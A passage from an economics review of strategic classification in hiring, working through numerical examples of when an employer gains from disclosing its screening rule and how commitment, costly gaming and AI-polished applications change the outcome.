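Disclosure helps the employer and hurts applicants when the course is expensive enough that high-ability applicants had been skipping it, but not so expensive that they still skip it after disclosure. When the course is cheap, applicants gain and the employer loses. Most applicants would have taken the course anyway, and after disclosure they no longer also need a proxy that happens to favor them to get the job. When neither type of applicant can afford the course, everyone loses, because the employer can no longer identify applicants worth their wage and hires nobody.

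At costs of 0.5 and 0.8, most of the employer's gain comes from hiring more people. Output per hire rises only from 1.22 to 1.30, but the number of hires rises from 46 to 100. An employer with only 46 vacancies could not make the extra hires. If all 100 applicants took the course and the employer chose 46 of them at random, each applicant's expected wage from taking it would be 0.46, less than the course costs either type, so they would not all take it. The gain at costs of 0.5 and 1.2 is less vulnerable to a limit on vacancies, since the employer hires only 40 people after disclosure.

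### Where the employer's gain comes from

Wang and colleagues trace the change in profit to three effects. The employer loses the information in the proxy. The course may become better or worse at separating the two types. And more applicants take the course, which raises their output.

Making the changes one at a time puts a number on each effect. The first step removes the proxy while applicants keep investing as before, the second lets them change their investment as if the course added nothing to output, and the third includes the output the course adds. A different order would divide the total differently among the effects. The figures are for a hundred applicants.

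| Costs (C_H, C_L) | Secret profit | Lost proxy | Changed separation | Higher output | Disclosed profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.2 | 10 | −10 | +40 | +20 | 60 |
| 0.5, 0.8 | 10 | −10 | 0 | +30 | 30 |
| 0.2, 0.6 | 34.3 | 0 | −8.6 | +4.3 | 30 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 33 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

At costs of 0.5 and 1.2, most of the gain comes from better separating high-ability applicants from the rest. Without the proxy, the employer would hire nobody. When only high-ability applicants take the course, it can hire all 40 of them at a profit of 1 each, before counting what they learned.

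At costs of 0.5 and 0.8, separation doesn't change, because all applicants skip the course under one screen and all take it under the other. The course adds 50 to output. The employer would lose 20 by hiring everyone untrained, so it makes a profit of 30 by hiring everyone trained.

The employer uses the proxy at costs of 0.2 and 0.6, but the value there is zero because, under the secret screen, it is indifferent about hiring people who have the course but not the proxy. It could ignore the proxy, hire them all and earn the same profit. Disclosure causes a loss because about nine low-ability applicants who used to skip the course, which revealed their low ability, now take it. Each produces 0.5 for a wage of 1.

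Wang's index of separation does not capture this last change. The index is 1 minus the share of all applicants who belong to the less common ability type in their group, where the two groups are people with the course and people without it. At costs of 0.2 and 0.6, high-ability applicants are the minority among those with the course both before and after disclosure, so the index stays at 0.6, although Wang says that separation gets worse in this region.

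The table also assumes that secrecy would have kept the proxy useful indefinitely, but applicants learn from past decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and manipulate their features in response to a weighted average of earlier rules. Hiding the rule then raises the guaranteed maximum number of mistakes the decision-maker will make, in some cases by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weighting on the past. That factor is 10 when γ is 0.9. This worst-case result doesn't show how the average employer would fare, but it suggests that secrecy can hurt an employer even when applicants have no productive feature to invest in.

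### How much the course has to add

When disclosure moves everyone from not investing to investing, the employer goes from hiring the 46 club members to hiring all hundred applicants. The other 54 cost 54 in wages. Without the course they would produce only 24, because just 12 of them have high ability. The course has to make up the missing 30, and since it raises the output of all hundred workers, it has to add at least 0.3 to each. In general, disclosure pays in this region if β is above

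β₁ = (1 − m)R − θ(1 − λ)α.

The first term is the wages of the extra hires, and the second is what they would produce without training. This is a shorter way of writing the threshold Wang and colleagues derive.

If the course adds only 0.25 to output, disclosure at costs of 0.5 and 0.8 lowers the employer's profit, from 0.10 to 0.05, instead of raising it. Applicants behave as before, so high-ability and low-ability applicants still lose 0.20 and 0.10, and all three parties are worse off. Applicants pay for the course because they need it to get the job, even though it isn't worth its price to anyone.

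| What the course adds to output (β) | Disclosed profit at costs of 0.5 and 0.8 | Disclosed profit at costs of 0.5 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The employer's profit under secrecy is 0.10 in every case. If only high-ability applicants can afford the course, the employer gains from disclosure even when the course teaches nothing, as in Spence's example. If both types can afford a course that teaches nothing, all the high-ability applicants and two-thirds of the low-ability ones take it, and the employer only breaks even on the people it hires. Wang says that the incentive to disclose becomes weakly stronger when β is this low. That is true compared with hiring everyone at a loss, but the employer still earns more under secrecy.

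An employer may struggle to learn β. Wang suggests that managers can work out which region they are in from the kind of job, the features they use and their past hiring data. But if nobody has taken the course under the secret screen, as at both of these pairs of costs, the employer has never seen a worker who has taken it and can't estimate what it adds. If only a few unusual applicants have taken it, they may be better workers for other reasons, which is the problem Miller and colleagues describe. The employer would learn more from a small trial in which it pays some new staff to take the course than from its records.

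### Winners and losers among applicants

Wang and colleagues state their welfare result for applicants as a group, but it also holds for each type separately in the regions of the table above. In C1 and C4, disclosure raises a high-ability applicant's chance of getting the job from 70% to 100%, but the applicant now takes the course at cost C_H. This leaves them worse off whenever C_H is more than 0.3, which is also the condition under which they skip the course under secrecy. In N3, disclosure raises a high-ability applicant's payoff by 0.3 and a low-ability applicant's by 0.7, which are their chances of being rejected under secrecy for lacking the proxy.

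Averages by type also combine people whom disclosure affects in opposite ways. At costs of 0.5 and 0.8, the hundred applicants divide like this:

| Applicants | Number | Secret payoff | Disclosed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ability, in the club | 28 | 1 | 0.50 |
| High ability, not in the club | 12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Low ability, in the club | 18 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Low ability, not in the club | 42 | 0 | 0.20 |

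More than half of the applicants gain from disclosure, although both types lose on average. Before they apply, none of them knows whether they will gain or lose, so all of them should prefer secrecy if they care only about their expected payoff. Someone who knew that they lacked the proxy, or who thought it unfair to reject people for not joining a chess club, would have a reason to prefer disclosure.

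Total surplus at these costs rises by only 6 per hundred applicants. The gain comes entirely from the 12 high-ability people whom the secret screen turned away. Each now produces 2.5 at a cost of 0.5, so together they add 24. For the other high-ability applicants, the course adds 0.5 to output and costs the same amount, so surplus doesn't change. For each of the 60 low-ability applicants, it adds 0.5 and costs 0.8, which reduces surplus by 18 in total. If the course cost low-ability applicants more than 0.9, total surplus would fall even though the employer would gain just as much.

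Wang likewise finds that disclosure can raise or lower total surplus wherever it changes investment. But in the calculation, applicants have no other use for their time, so someone the firm rejects produces nothing and someone it hires at a loss still adds to the total. If rejected applicants would find work elsewhere, the large gains in total surplus at low costs would shrink, because those gains come from the employer hiring many more people.

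### The result depends on the equilibrium

In C1 and C4, the employer gains if applicants are in the equilibrium they like best, in which nobody takes the course while the screen is secret. Other equilibria exist at the same costs.

| Costs (C_H, C_L) | Who invests under the secret screen | Profit | High-ability payoff | Low-ability payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.2 | Nobody | 0.10 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.30 → 0 |
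| 0.5, 1.2 | 36% of high-ability applicants | 0.21 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.21 → 0 |
| 0.5, 1.2 | All high-ability applicants | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 → 0 |
| 0.5, 0.8 | Nobody | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.30 → 0.20 |
| 0.5, 0.8 | 36% of high-ability applicants | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.21 → 0.20 |
| 0.5, 0.8 | All high-ability and 86% of low-ability applicants | 0.34 → 0.30 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0 → 0.20 |

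The effect of disclosure depends on which equilibrium held beforehand. At costs of 0.5 and 1.2, the employer gains 0.50, 0.39 or nothing, depending on that equilibrium. At costs of 0.5 and 0.8, disclosure helps the employer and hurts applicants if nobody had been investing, but it slightly hurts the employer and helps both types of applicant if most people had been investing.

The headline result, that disclosure can increase profit, therefore depends on whether secrecy has kept able applicants from investing. The model alone can't establish this, but an employer can check. If most of the applicants it would want to hire already have the course, disclosure would add little. If hardly any do, and those without it say they can afford it, the case for disclosure is much stronger.

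### Whether both sides can gain

In Wang and colleagues' analysis, there is no non-empty region where both the employer and applicants gain from disclosure. They conclude that the two sides usually want opposite things, but they claim an exception in a region they call C2, which is in fact empty. There, they claim, both sides prefer disclosure if β is large enough. At costs of 0.5 and 0.6, for example, this would mean that profit rises from 0.21 to 0.30, while high-ability applicants stay at 0.50 and low-ability applicants go from 0.21 to 0.40.

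The conclusion may still be right for other reasons. The three equilibria that do exist at these costs give the following results.

| Who invests under the secret screen | Profit | High-ability payoff | Low-ability payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.30 → 0.40 |
| 80% of high-ability and 68% of low-ability applicants | 0.27 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.17 → 0.40 |
| All high-ability and 86% of low-ability applicants | 0.34 → 0.30 | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0 → 0.40 |

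Disclosure makes everyone better off if some applicants of each type had been investing before it. This kind of equilibrium also exists at costs of 0.1 and 0.2, where disclosure would raise profit from 0.27 to 0.30, high-ability payoffs from 0.68 to 0.90 and low-ability payoffs from 0.29 to 0.80. So the employer doesn't always lose from disclosure when the course is cheap, although the main table suggests it does.

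If nobody was investing before disclosure, the employer and low-ability applicants gain from it, while high-ability applicants lose. Applicants as a group lose slightly when the course costs are 0.5 and 0.6, but at costs of 0.4 and 0.5 their average payoff rises from 0.46 to 0.54. Profit again rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The employer and applicants as a group can therefore both prefer disclosure. The employer and each type of applicant all prefer it only in the equilibrium where some of each type invest, which applicants would not choose.

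*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) also finds conditions under which both the decision-maker and the people it assesses gain. The reason is related, since changing a causal feature changes the outcome as well as the score. But the paper compares a decision-maker who anticipates how people will adapt with one who doesn't, which is a different question from whether to publish the rule. It also assumes that outcomes are uncertain only within a limited range of features, and that people can move out of that range with acceptable effort.

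### A more predictive proxy

Within a region, the better an employer's secret proxy, the less the employer gains from disclosure. At costs of 0.5 and 0.95, for example, nobody takes the course under secrecy and everyone does after disclosure. As λ rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the secret proxy picks out more of the able applicants, and profit under secrecy rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Profit under disclosure stays at 0.30, so the gain from disclosure falls from 0.20 to zero. The threshold β₁ rises from 0.30 to 0.50 over the same range.

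But λ also affects who invests. At costs of 0.2 and 1.2, high-ability applicants stop taking the course under secrecy once λ passes 0.8. Below that point, the employer earns 0.60 with either screen. At λ = 0.9, it earns only 0.30 under secrecy, compared with 0.60 under disclosure.

In the equilibrium applicants like best, the employer would therefore be better off with a worse proxy. By the model's formulas, a firm with the weak proxy is indifferent between secrecy and disclosure, though Wang presents this equilibrium as a case in which a firm prefers secrecy when the proxy is weak and disclosure when it is strong.

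Wang also says that a higher λ enlarges both C1 and C4, making disclosure attractive at more combinations of costs. But C1 grows only until λ reaches two-thirds.

A strong proxy also makes it more likely that disclosure lowers total surplus when it benefits the employer. With λ at 0.95 and costs of 0.8 and 1.2, disclosure raises profit from 0.35 to 0.60. But the secret screen already identified 95% of the high-ability applicants, and disclosure makes each of them spend 0.8 on a course that adds only 0.5 to output. Their payoff falls from 0.95 to 0.20, and total surplus falls from 0.76 to 0.68.

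### More high-ability applicants

The share of high-ability applicants, θ, doesn't affect which costs fall in which region. It changes the employer's decision only in C1, where the employer hires everyone after disclosure. Each low-ability worker hired produces less than the wage, so disclosure is more attractive when there are fewer of them. If θ is 0.35 instead of 0.4, the course has to add 0.35 to output instead of 0.30 for disclosure to pay, and with β at 0.5 the gain from disclosure falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

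In C4 the employer avoids low-ability applicants altogether after disclosure, so it gains at every value of θ. The size of the gain depends on θ, but only slightly in the example, where it is 0.50 when 40% of applicants have high ability and 0.475 when 35% do.

An employer can influence θ by choosing where to advertise. In C1, an employer that recruits from a strong pool has more reason to publish its rule than one that accepts applications from anyone. Publishing the rule may also change who applies, but the model fixes the pool in advance.

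### When gaming is costly

The main model assumes that anyone can copy the proxy with almost no effort or expense. Wang relaxes this assumption, giving examples of proxies that are harder to copy, such as the number of international conferences a doctoral applicant has attended, or the pace and pitch of a candidate's voice in a recorded interview. The secret screen works as before, because applicants still don't know what to copy. Under disclosure, some applicants now decide that copying isn't worth it, so the proxy remains partly informative.

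Suppose joining the chess club costs 0.3, and the course still costs 0.5 for high-ability applicants and 0.8 for low-ability ones. In the equilibrium Wang describes, the employer hires only people with both features. A high-ability applicant outside the club can get both for 0.8, but a low-ability one would have to pay 1.1, which is more than the wage. The employer therefore hires all 40 high-ability applicants and only the 18 low-ability ones who were already members. Its profit is 0.51, compared with 0.30 when joining is free. The average payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.41 for high-ability applicants and from 0.20 to 0.06 for low-ability ones.

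Wang concludes that costly gaming can only strengthen the case for disclosure. But Wang identifies one equilibrium for each range of costs without comparing it with others, and the conclusion can fail when there is more than one. Suppose joining the club costs more than the wage, so nobody joins after disclosure, and the course costs 0.5 for high-ability applicants and 1.2 for low-ability applicants. In Wang's equilibrium, all high-ability applicants take the course and profit is 0.60. In another equilibrium, the employer keeps hiring the 46 existing club members without requiring the course, and only the 12 high-ability applicants outside the club take it. Nobody can gain by changing only their own decision, and profit is 0.28.

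Both types of applicant prefer the second equilibrium, so the selection rule used in the main model would pick it. Disclosure still raises the employer's profit above the 0.10 earned under secrecy, but by much less than when everyone can copy the proxy. This is because a proxy that nobody can game still lets able applicants avoid investing, whereas gaming makes the proxy uninformative, which helps the employer in this case.

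This also conflicts somewhat with the model's account of where λ comes from, which relies on everyone trying many features that are easy to acquire. If each feature were hard to acquire, people would try fewer, and the correlation with ability would need another source.

### When the employer sets the wage

In the regions where disclosure benefits the employer at a fixed wage, Wang finds that it still does when the employer can lower wages to make up for any lower productivity under a secret screen. The employer chooses a separate wage for each screen, no higher than the original one. It can cut wages further under disclosure than under secrecy because high-ability applicants can no longer rely on the proxy, so a lower wage is enough to make the course worth taking.

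In the example, if the firm discloses the screen and sets a wage of 0.85, everyone still takes the course, which costs high-ability applicants 0.5 and low-ability applicants 0.8. Profit rises from 0.30 to 0.45, while payoffs fall from 0.50 to 0.35 for high-ability applicants and from 0.20 to 0.05 for low-ability applicants. Wang reports only the effect on the firm, but a flexible wage increases applicants' losses from disclosure.

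Wang also sets a floor on the wage under secrecy, at the level where the proxy would stop being useful. Here the floor is 0.94, so the employer can save very little, and profit under secrecy is at most 0.13. Applicants in the model have no other job options, so without the floor the employer could offer almost nothing, hire all hundred untrained and earn nearly 0.80. A more realistic model would let other firms bid for the same applicants, which might also force the employer to pay trained workers some of the value the course adds.

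### When applicants misjudge the proxy

Suppose again that applicants believe λ is 0.9 when it is 0.7, perhaps because they have heard that the firm's algorithm is extremely accurate. At costs of 0.2 and 1.2, high-ability applicants skip the course, although taking it would give them 0.80 instead of 0.70.

The employer's profit under secrecy is then 0.10, compared with 0.60 if applicants had judged correctly. Disclosure raises it to 0.60. High-ability applicants also gain, as their actual payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.80, while low-ability applicants lose the 0.30 they received under secrecy. If applicants had held correct beliefs, disclosure would have changed nothing for anyone at these costs.

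If applicants underrate the proxy instead, more of them invest under secrecy and the employer has less to gain from disclosure. Wang finds that the employer still gains at some costs. Which mistake is more common among real applicants is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how the employer describes its screen. A firm that advertises the accuracy of a secret algorithm could discourage the investment it wants.

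## Disclosure when the employer is bound by the published rule

So far the employer has published its rule but stayed free to depart from it. Once applications arrive, such an employer hires anyone who looks worth the wage given the information it still has, whatever it announced. Applicants foresee this, so they ignore any part of the announcement that the employer would later want to break. Under commitment, the employer must apply the published rule even when it would rather not. It can then credibly promise, for instance, to reject some applicants it knows to be good, and that promise can change who invests.

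### Hiring only some of the people who invest

Wang solves a version of the two-feature model in which the employer publishes its hiring probabilities and must keep to them. In the running example, suppose the course costs high-ability applicants 0.5 and low-ability applicants 0.8. Without commitment, everyone takes the course, the employer hires them all, and profit is 0.30 per applicant.

Suppose the employer instead binds itself to hire 80% of the people who have taken the course, by lottery, and nobody else. Taking the course now brings an expected wage of 0.8, which is exactly what it costs a low-ability applicant. Low-ability applicants gain nothing from it and stay out. (If some still took it, the employer could promise 79%.) High-ability applicants gain 0.3, so they all take it. The employer hires 32 of them, each producing 2.5 for a wage of 1, and makes a profit of 0.48. In general,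 the hiring probability that keeps low-ability applicants out is C_L/R, and profit is

(C_L/R) × θ(α + β − R).

This plan fails without commitment. Once the applications are in, the employer can see that all 40 people with the course have high ability, and it would earn another 12 by hiring the remaining eight. If applicants expected this, the course would guarantee a job, low-ability applicants would take it because they would gain 0.2, and profit would fall back to 0.30.

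| Screen, at costs of 0.5 and 0.8 | Who takes the course | Profit | High-ability payoff | Low-ability payoff | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Nobody | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Secret | 36% of high-ability applicants | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Secret | All high-ability and 86% of low-ability applicants | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Disclosed, no commitment | Everyone | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
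| Disclosed, bound to hire 80% of those with the course | All high-ability applicants | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |

The bound employer earns more than under secrecy, whichever equilibrium applicants were in. High-ability applicants lose in every comparison, and low-ability applicants either lose or stay at zero. Wang finds that commitment never lowers the employer's profit from disclosure and makes applicants worse off wherever the employer uses such a lottery.

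The employer could also keep low-ability applicants out of the course without a lottery, by hiring everyone who has taken it and 20% of those who haven't. Low-ability applicants skip the course as long as it raises their chance of being hired by no more than 80 percentage points. The employer would earn 60 from the 40 high-ability workers and lose 12 on the others, so its profit would again be 0.48. But high-ability applicants would get 0.50 and low-ability applicants 0.20, the same as under disclosure without commitment, and total surplus would be 0.80.

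Wang's payoff formulas don't include this rule. The rule is more profitable than the lottery whenever θ(α + β) is greater than R, and in the example the two are equal. But the employer would have to hire 12 people it knows will produce nothing, and applicants may find that promise hard to believe.

### When commitment changes the decision to disclose

Commitment matters most when low-ability applicants can barely afford the course. In the example, the lottery is worth using if the course costs them between 0.5 and 1. Above 1, they don't take the course even without the lottery. Below 0.5, the employer would have to turn away so many good applicants that hiring everyone is better for it.

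Within that range, commitment can make disclosure better for the employer than secrecy where it previously wasn't. At costs of 0.2 and 0.6, the employer earns 0.34 under secrecy and 0.30 under disclosure without commitment. A bound employer earns 0.36 by hiring 60% of applicants who took the course. High-ability applicants get 0.40, down from 0.63 under secrecy.

The course also doesn't have to add as much to output. If it adds only 0.25 and the costs are 0.5 and 0.8, disclosure without commitment reduces profit from 0.10 to 0.05. With commitment, disclosure raises profit to 0.40, because the employer no longer hires anyone of low ability.

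A shortage of jobs can sometimes make the promise unnecessary. Suppose the employer has only 32 vacancies and draws lots among applicants who have taken the course. If only the 40 high-ability applicants take it, the employer would like to hire them all but can hire only 32, so each has an 80% chance. A low-ability applicant who also took the course would push the chance below 80% and lose money, so low-ability applicants stay out even though the employer has promised nothing.

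### Costs that sort applicants but produce nothing

If the course taught nothing, the bound employer would still earn 0.32 at these costs by using it to sort applicants. High-ability applicants would together spend 20 on it. Total surplus would be 0.44, compared with 0.56 if the screen were secret and nobody took the course.

An employer can also create such costs by anticipating gaming. Suppose good candidates score at least 60 on a test and weak ones score less, and anyone can buy coaching that adds up to 10 points without making them better at the job. If the published cutoff is 60, weak candidates who would score over 50 can pay to get in. An employer who foresees this can bind itself to a cutoff of 70, which only good candidates can reach. It then makes no hiring mistakes, but good candidates who would have scored between 60 and 70 must pay for coaching. If coaching didn't exist, a cutoff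 of 60 would identify the same candidates without that expense.

A 2019 paper by Milli, Miller and colleagues on the social cost of strategic classification drew attention to this burden. Wang cites the paper to support the conclusion that a decision-maker benefits from being able to commit to a rule, at the expense of the people it assesses. That conclusion holds for the lottery and the raised cutoff, but not for every published rule, because commitment can also make gaming less worthwhile.

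### Giving less weight to what applicants can game

In the coaching example, everyone can add the same 10 points, so the employer can allow for them. The problem is harder if some applicants are better at gaming than others, because a high score may then come from talent or from coaching. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this problem for linear rules, which multiply an applicant's score by a weight and add a constant. One of their applications is a firm that wants to give its most important tasks to its most talented employees.

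Each applicant has a natural score, which is what they would get without gaming, and a gaming ability. The more weight the employer puts on the score, the more it pays to inflate it, and people with high gaming ability inflate it most:

observed score = natural score + w × gaming ability,

where w is the weight. The employer wants its rating of each applicant to be as close as possible to their natural score. Suppose natural scores and gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, and the employer sets the constant so that ratings are right on average. Then

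average squared error = (1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the error from using only part of the natural score. The second is the error from gaming, which inflates the score that the employer then multiplies by w. After applicants have responded, the weight that would best predict their natural scores is 1/(1 + w²).

| Rule | Published weight | Best weight after applicants respond | Average squared error |
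|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Best rule with commitment | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Rule the employer has no wish to revise | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Rule that overlooks gaming | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An employer that overlooks gaming does no better than one that ignores the score. If it retrains its screen on the new data, it lowers the weight from 1 to 0.50. Applicants then game less, so retraining on the next round of data raises the weight to 0.80. After enough rounds, the weight settles at 0.68, the equilibrium without commitment.

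A bound employer does better with a weight of 0.59 than with 0.68. Because 0.68 was already the best use of the data, a slightly lower weight barely affects how well the employer uses it, but reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. After publishing 0.59, the employer will be tempted to use 0.74, which would cut its error from 0.29 to 0.26. If applicants expected it to switch, they would game more and the advantage would disappear.

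In Frankel and Kartik's model, commitment lowers the weight from 0.68 to 0.59. The average cost of gaming, which is wasteful, is proportional to the square of the weight, so it falls by about 25%. Applicants' average rating is the same under both rules, so on average they gain from the lower cost, unlike the applicants in Wang's lottery.

Wang points out that the employer in Frankel and Kartik's model gives a feature less weight to discourage gaming, whereas the employer in the two-feature model does so to make applicants compete by taking the course.

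Frankel and Kartik identify two reasons for an employer to raise the weight instead. First, gaming ability may itself be useful at work, since someone who studies well for a test may also learn well on the job. In the example, the employer should commit to a higher weight than it would settle on without commitment if gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what it wants to predict. Second, the employer may value the effort itself. Learning statistics to prepare for a test is an investment, and an employer should be cautious about discouraging it.

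Competition may also keep an employer from following the advice. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to other banks. An employer competing for staff would presumably face the same disadvantage, and so would be tempted to use everything it knows about each applicant.

### Letting a vendor make the commitment

An employer that can't bind itself to a published rule could let an intermediary do the weighting. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball 2019, published in a journal in 2025) analyzes an intermediary that observes several features, combines them using a formula it has committed to, and gives the employer only the resulting score. Applicants know the formula. Withholding the features from the employer provides the commitment, because the employer can use the score however it likes but can't reweight features it never sees.

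The employer must still be willing to use the score without adjusting it. If the vendor reduced every weight, the employer would notice that the scores understated the differences between applicants and would scale them up again. The vendor therefore has to give some features less weight than the data would justify and others more, so that the score remains correct on average.

Ball derives which features fall on which side when their errors are unrelated. A feature is a candidate for less weight if applicants differ widely in how well they can game it. More surprisingly, so is a feature that would be very accurate without gaming. An accurate feature attracts a large weight, and a large weight attracts gaming. The ordering depends on the ratio

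(spread of the feature's natural error)³ / (spread of gaming ability on that feature),

and the features with the lowest ratios lose the most weight relative to what the data would justify.

In one of Ball's examples, two features are equally accurate, but gaming ability varies twice as much on the second. Solving it numerically gives these weights:

| Arrangement | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Average squared error |
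|---|---|---|---|
| Employer sees both features, no commitment | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.377 |
| Employer sees only the vendor's score | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.376 |
| Employer sees both features and is bound | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.375 |

If nobody could game either feature, the error would be 0.333, so the vendor recovers very little of the loss in this case. With a single feature, the vendor would recover none of it, because the employer could work out the feature from the score. Ball also assumes that changing a feature never makes anyone more productive, so the analysis applies to features like chess club membership but not to ones like statistics courses.

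### When applicants differ widely in how well they polish

In Frankel and Kartik's model, the best weight in a linear rule falls toward zero as gaming ability becomes more spread out. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, show that in the limit no rule, linear or nonlinear, can preserve any of the information.

In Qian and Yu's model, an employer with a fixed number of positions sees each applicant's observable quality, a summary of credentials and work history, but not their latent quality. Applicants submit a report about their latent quality, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment, and can inflate the report at a cost. That cost is lower for applicants with more polishing skill, which Qian and Yu call manipulation ability and which has no value on the job. Generative AI motivates the model because it may lower the cost for everyone and increase the differences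 between people who use it well and badly. The employer commits to a rule that gives a hiring probability for each combination of observable quality and report.

A simple case shows why the differences matter. Suppose applicants with identical credentials have a latent quality of either 0 or 1, and getting the job is worth 1 to them. Inflating a report by *a* points lowers an applicant's payoff by (*a*/*s*)², where *s* is the applicant's polishing skill, so an applicant with a skill of 5 will add at most 5 points. The employer hires anyone whose report reaches a published bar. Polishing skill is spread evenly over the range in the table.

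| Range of polishing skill | Bar | Share of good applicants who pass | Share of weak applicants who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 to 11 | 6 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 to 101 | 51 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 to 101 | 101 | 100% | 0% |

As the range widens, a point of latent quality matters less relative to the differences in skill, and the employer learns almost nothing from whether an applicant passes. The last row shows that high skill alone doesn't cause this problem. When all applicants polish very well, and about equally so, the employer can raise the bar and still tell good applicants from weak ones.

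Qian and Yu prove the general result for all rules, including lotteries and menus that offer better odds for stronger reports. As polishing skill varies more and more among applicants with the same credentials, the value that reports can add shrinks to zero. The best rule for society, counting both the quality of the hires and what applicants put into polishing, then chooses almost exactly the people the employer would have chosen on observable quality alone. Qian and Yu call this "strategic feature collapse". The result holds in the limit, and they also show that convergence can be extremely slow, depending on how skill is distributed.

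### A second way in

Reports keep some value before that limit, and Qian and Yu propose a dual-track rule to capture it. The employer hires applicants with high observable quality directly, without asking for a report. Some applicants who fall short can still be hired if they submit a report that meets a very high bar. The employer raises the cutoff for direct hiring slightly to make room for them.

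The bar works because skill at polishing has an upper limit. If skill ranges from 1 to 11, no weak applicant can reach a bar just above 11. A good applicant needs to add only about 10 points, so those with skill above 10, roughly a tenth of good applicants, can pass. If skill ranges from 1 to 101, only about one in a hundred good applicants can pass a bar just above the maximum. A passing report still identifies a good applicant, but fewer good applicants pass as the range of skill widens.

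Those who pass also spend nearly the whole value of the job on polishing. Such an extra hire benefits society only if the gain in quality over the person displaced from the direct track exceeds that spending. Qian and Yu therefore set the bar separately for each level of observable quality and close the route to groups in which such hires wouldn't benefit society.

Under further conditions on costs and the distribution of skill, they prove that the best dual-track rule achieves almost the same gain as the best rule of any kind. The shortfall becomes negligible relative to 1/s, where s measures the spread of skill. When costs rise with the square of polishing, as in the table, a single bar for each group is enough. With some other cost functions, the employer does better by adding a lower bar that gives applicants who clear it a small chance of being hired.

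The gain from reports can be tiny. In one example, the employer hires half of all applicants, and choosing on observable quality alone produces a value of 1.375 per applicant. Reports can add about 0.0098/s, or roughly 0.001 when s is 10. If skill has no upper limit within any group, reports add nothing on this scale. They are more useful when skill varies less. In a numerical example with skill between 0.5 and 1, the dual-track rule picks out some applicants with poor credentials but high latent quality, and its hiring pattern resembles that of a much more complicated optimized rule.

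### Reports that change no hire

Qian and Yu also consider an employer that cares only about the quality of its hires. Such an employer chooses almost the same people as would be best for society, but it has no reason to limit what applicants spend.

Suppose everyone's polishing skill is between 101 and 104, latent quality is between 0 and 1, and the employer wants to hire exactly the applicants above a certain level of observable quality. It could hire them outright or first require each of them to submit a report of at least 100. All of them would comply, since each can reach 100 for less than the job is worth, so the employer would hire the same people either way. But under the requirement, an applicant with a latent quality of 0.5 and a skill of 102 would spend 95% of the value of the job on a report that made no difference to the decision.

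Qian and Yu prove that this waste can approach the entire value of the jobs to the people who get them. The waste gets this large only if polishing becomes easier for everyone much faster than the differences between people grow. In their example, the employer is indifferent between demanding the report and dropping it, so it has no reason in the model to choose the wasteful version. An employer that had to pay someone to read the reports would drop them, but one that reads them automatically, or keeps asking for cover letters out of habit, might not.

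### If polishing skill goes with ability

These results depend on the assumption that, among applicants with the same observable quality, polishing skill is independent of latent quality. Qian and Yu give the example of surgeons with similar experience, whose skill at improving a résumé with AI need not reflect their skill at surgery. The assumption is less plausible for jobs that involve writing or daily use of the same AI tools.

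If better workers are also better polishers, reports can remain useful however widely skill varies. In the case with skill between 1 and 11, suppose good applicants have skill from 6 to 11 and weak ones from 1 to 6. A bar just above 6 then admits every good applicant and no weak ones. The employer is selecting on polishing skill, but that skill now indicates quality. This resembles Frankel and Kartik's exception for gaming ability that is useful in itself.

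Qian and Yu cite evidence against this assumption, since AI assistance seems to help less able writers and weaker applicants most. The studies did not test the assumption directly, so they don't settle the matter. If AI does help weaker applicants more among those with the same credentials, the case for relying on observable quality probably becomes stronger. With the two ranges swapped, a bar of 6 would admit every weak applicant and only a fifth of the good ones. The dual-track rule would also work less well, because the people best able to reach a very high bar would include more weak applicants.

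The model also takes observable quality as fixed. If applicants can acquire credentials, an employer that hires on observable quality alone gives them a strong reason to do so, just as disclosure gave applicants a strong reason to take the statistics course.

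## Disclosing part of the rule or keeping it vague

An employer can reveal part of its screening rule, for example by listing the topics an interview could cover or by saying which features count without giving their weights. Even if it says nothing, applicants may learn something from friends who applied earlier. Applicants who know only part of the rule have to decide what to work on as well as how hard to work, and a vague rule may lead them to prepare more broadly or to give up.

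### Announcing what a test will cover

Suppose a firm wants to hire people who know statistics, a subject with 100 topics, but an interview leaves time for questions on only ten. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) studies whether to announce such questions in advance. The article is about school exams, but it starts with police on a road. Drivers who know where the police are will speed everywhere else. But if there are few police and drivers don't know where they are, the risk of a fine on any one mile is so small that drivers may speed everywhere.

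In the model, an exam covers m of n topics. Learning a topic costs a student V, and missing a question costs K. If the school announces the questions, the student learns those topics as long as V is less than K, and ignores the rest. If any topic could come up, each does so with probability m/n, so the student learns a topic only if V is less than (m/n)K. A student for whom every topic costs the same will therefore learn all of them or none. Announcing the questions leads to more learning when

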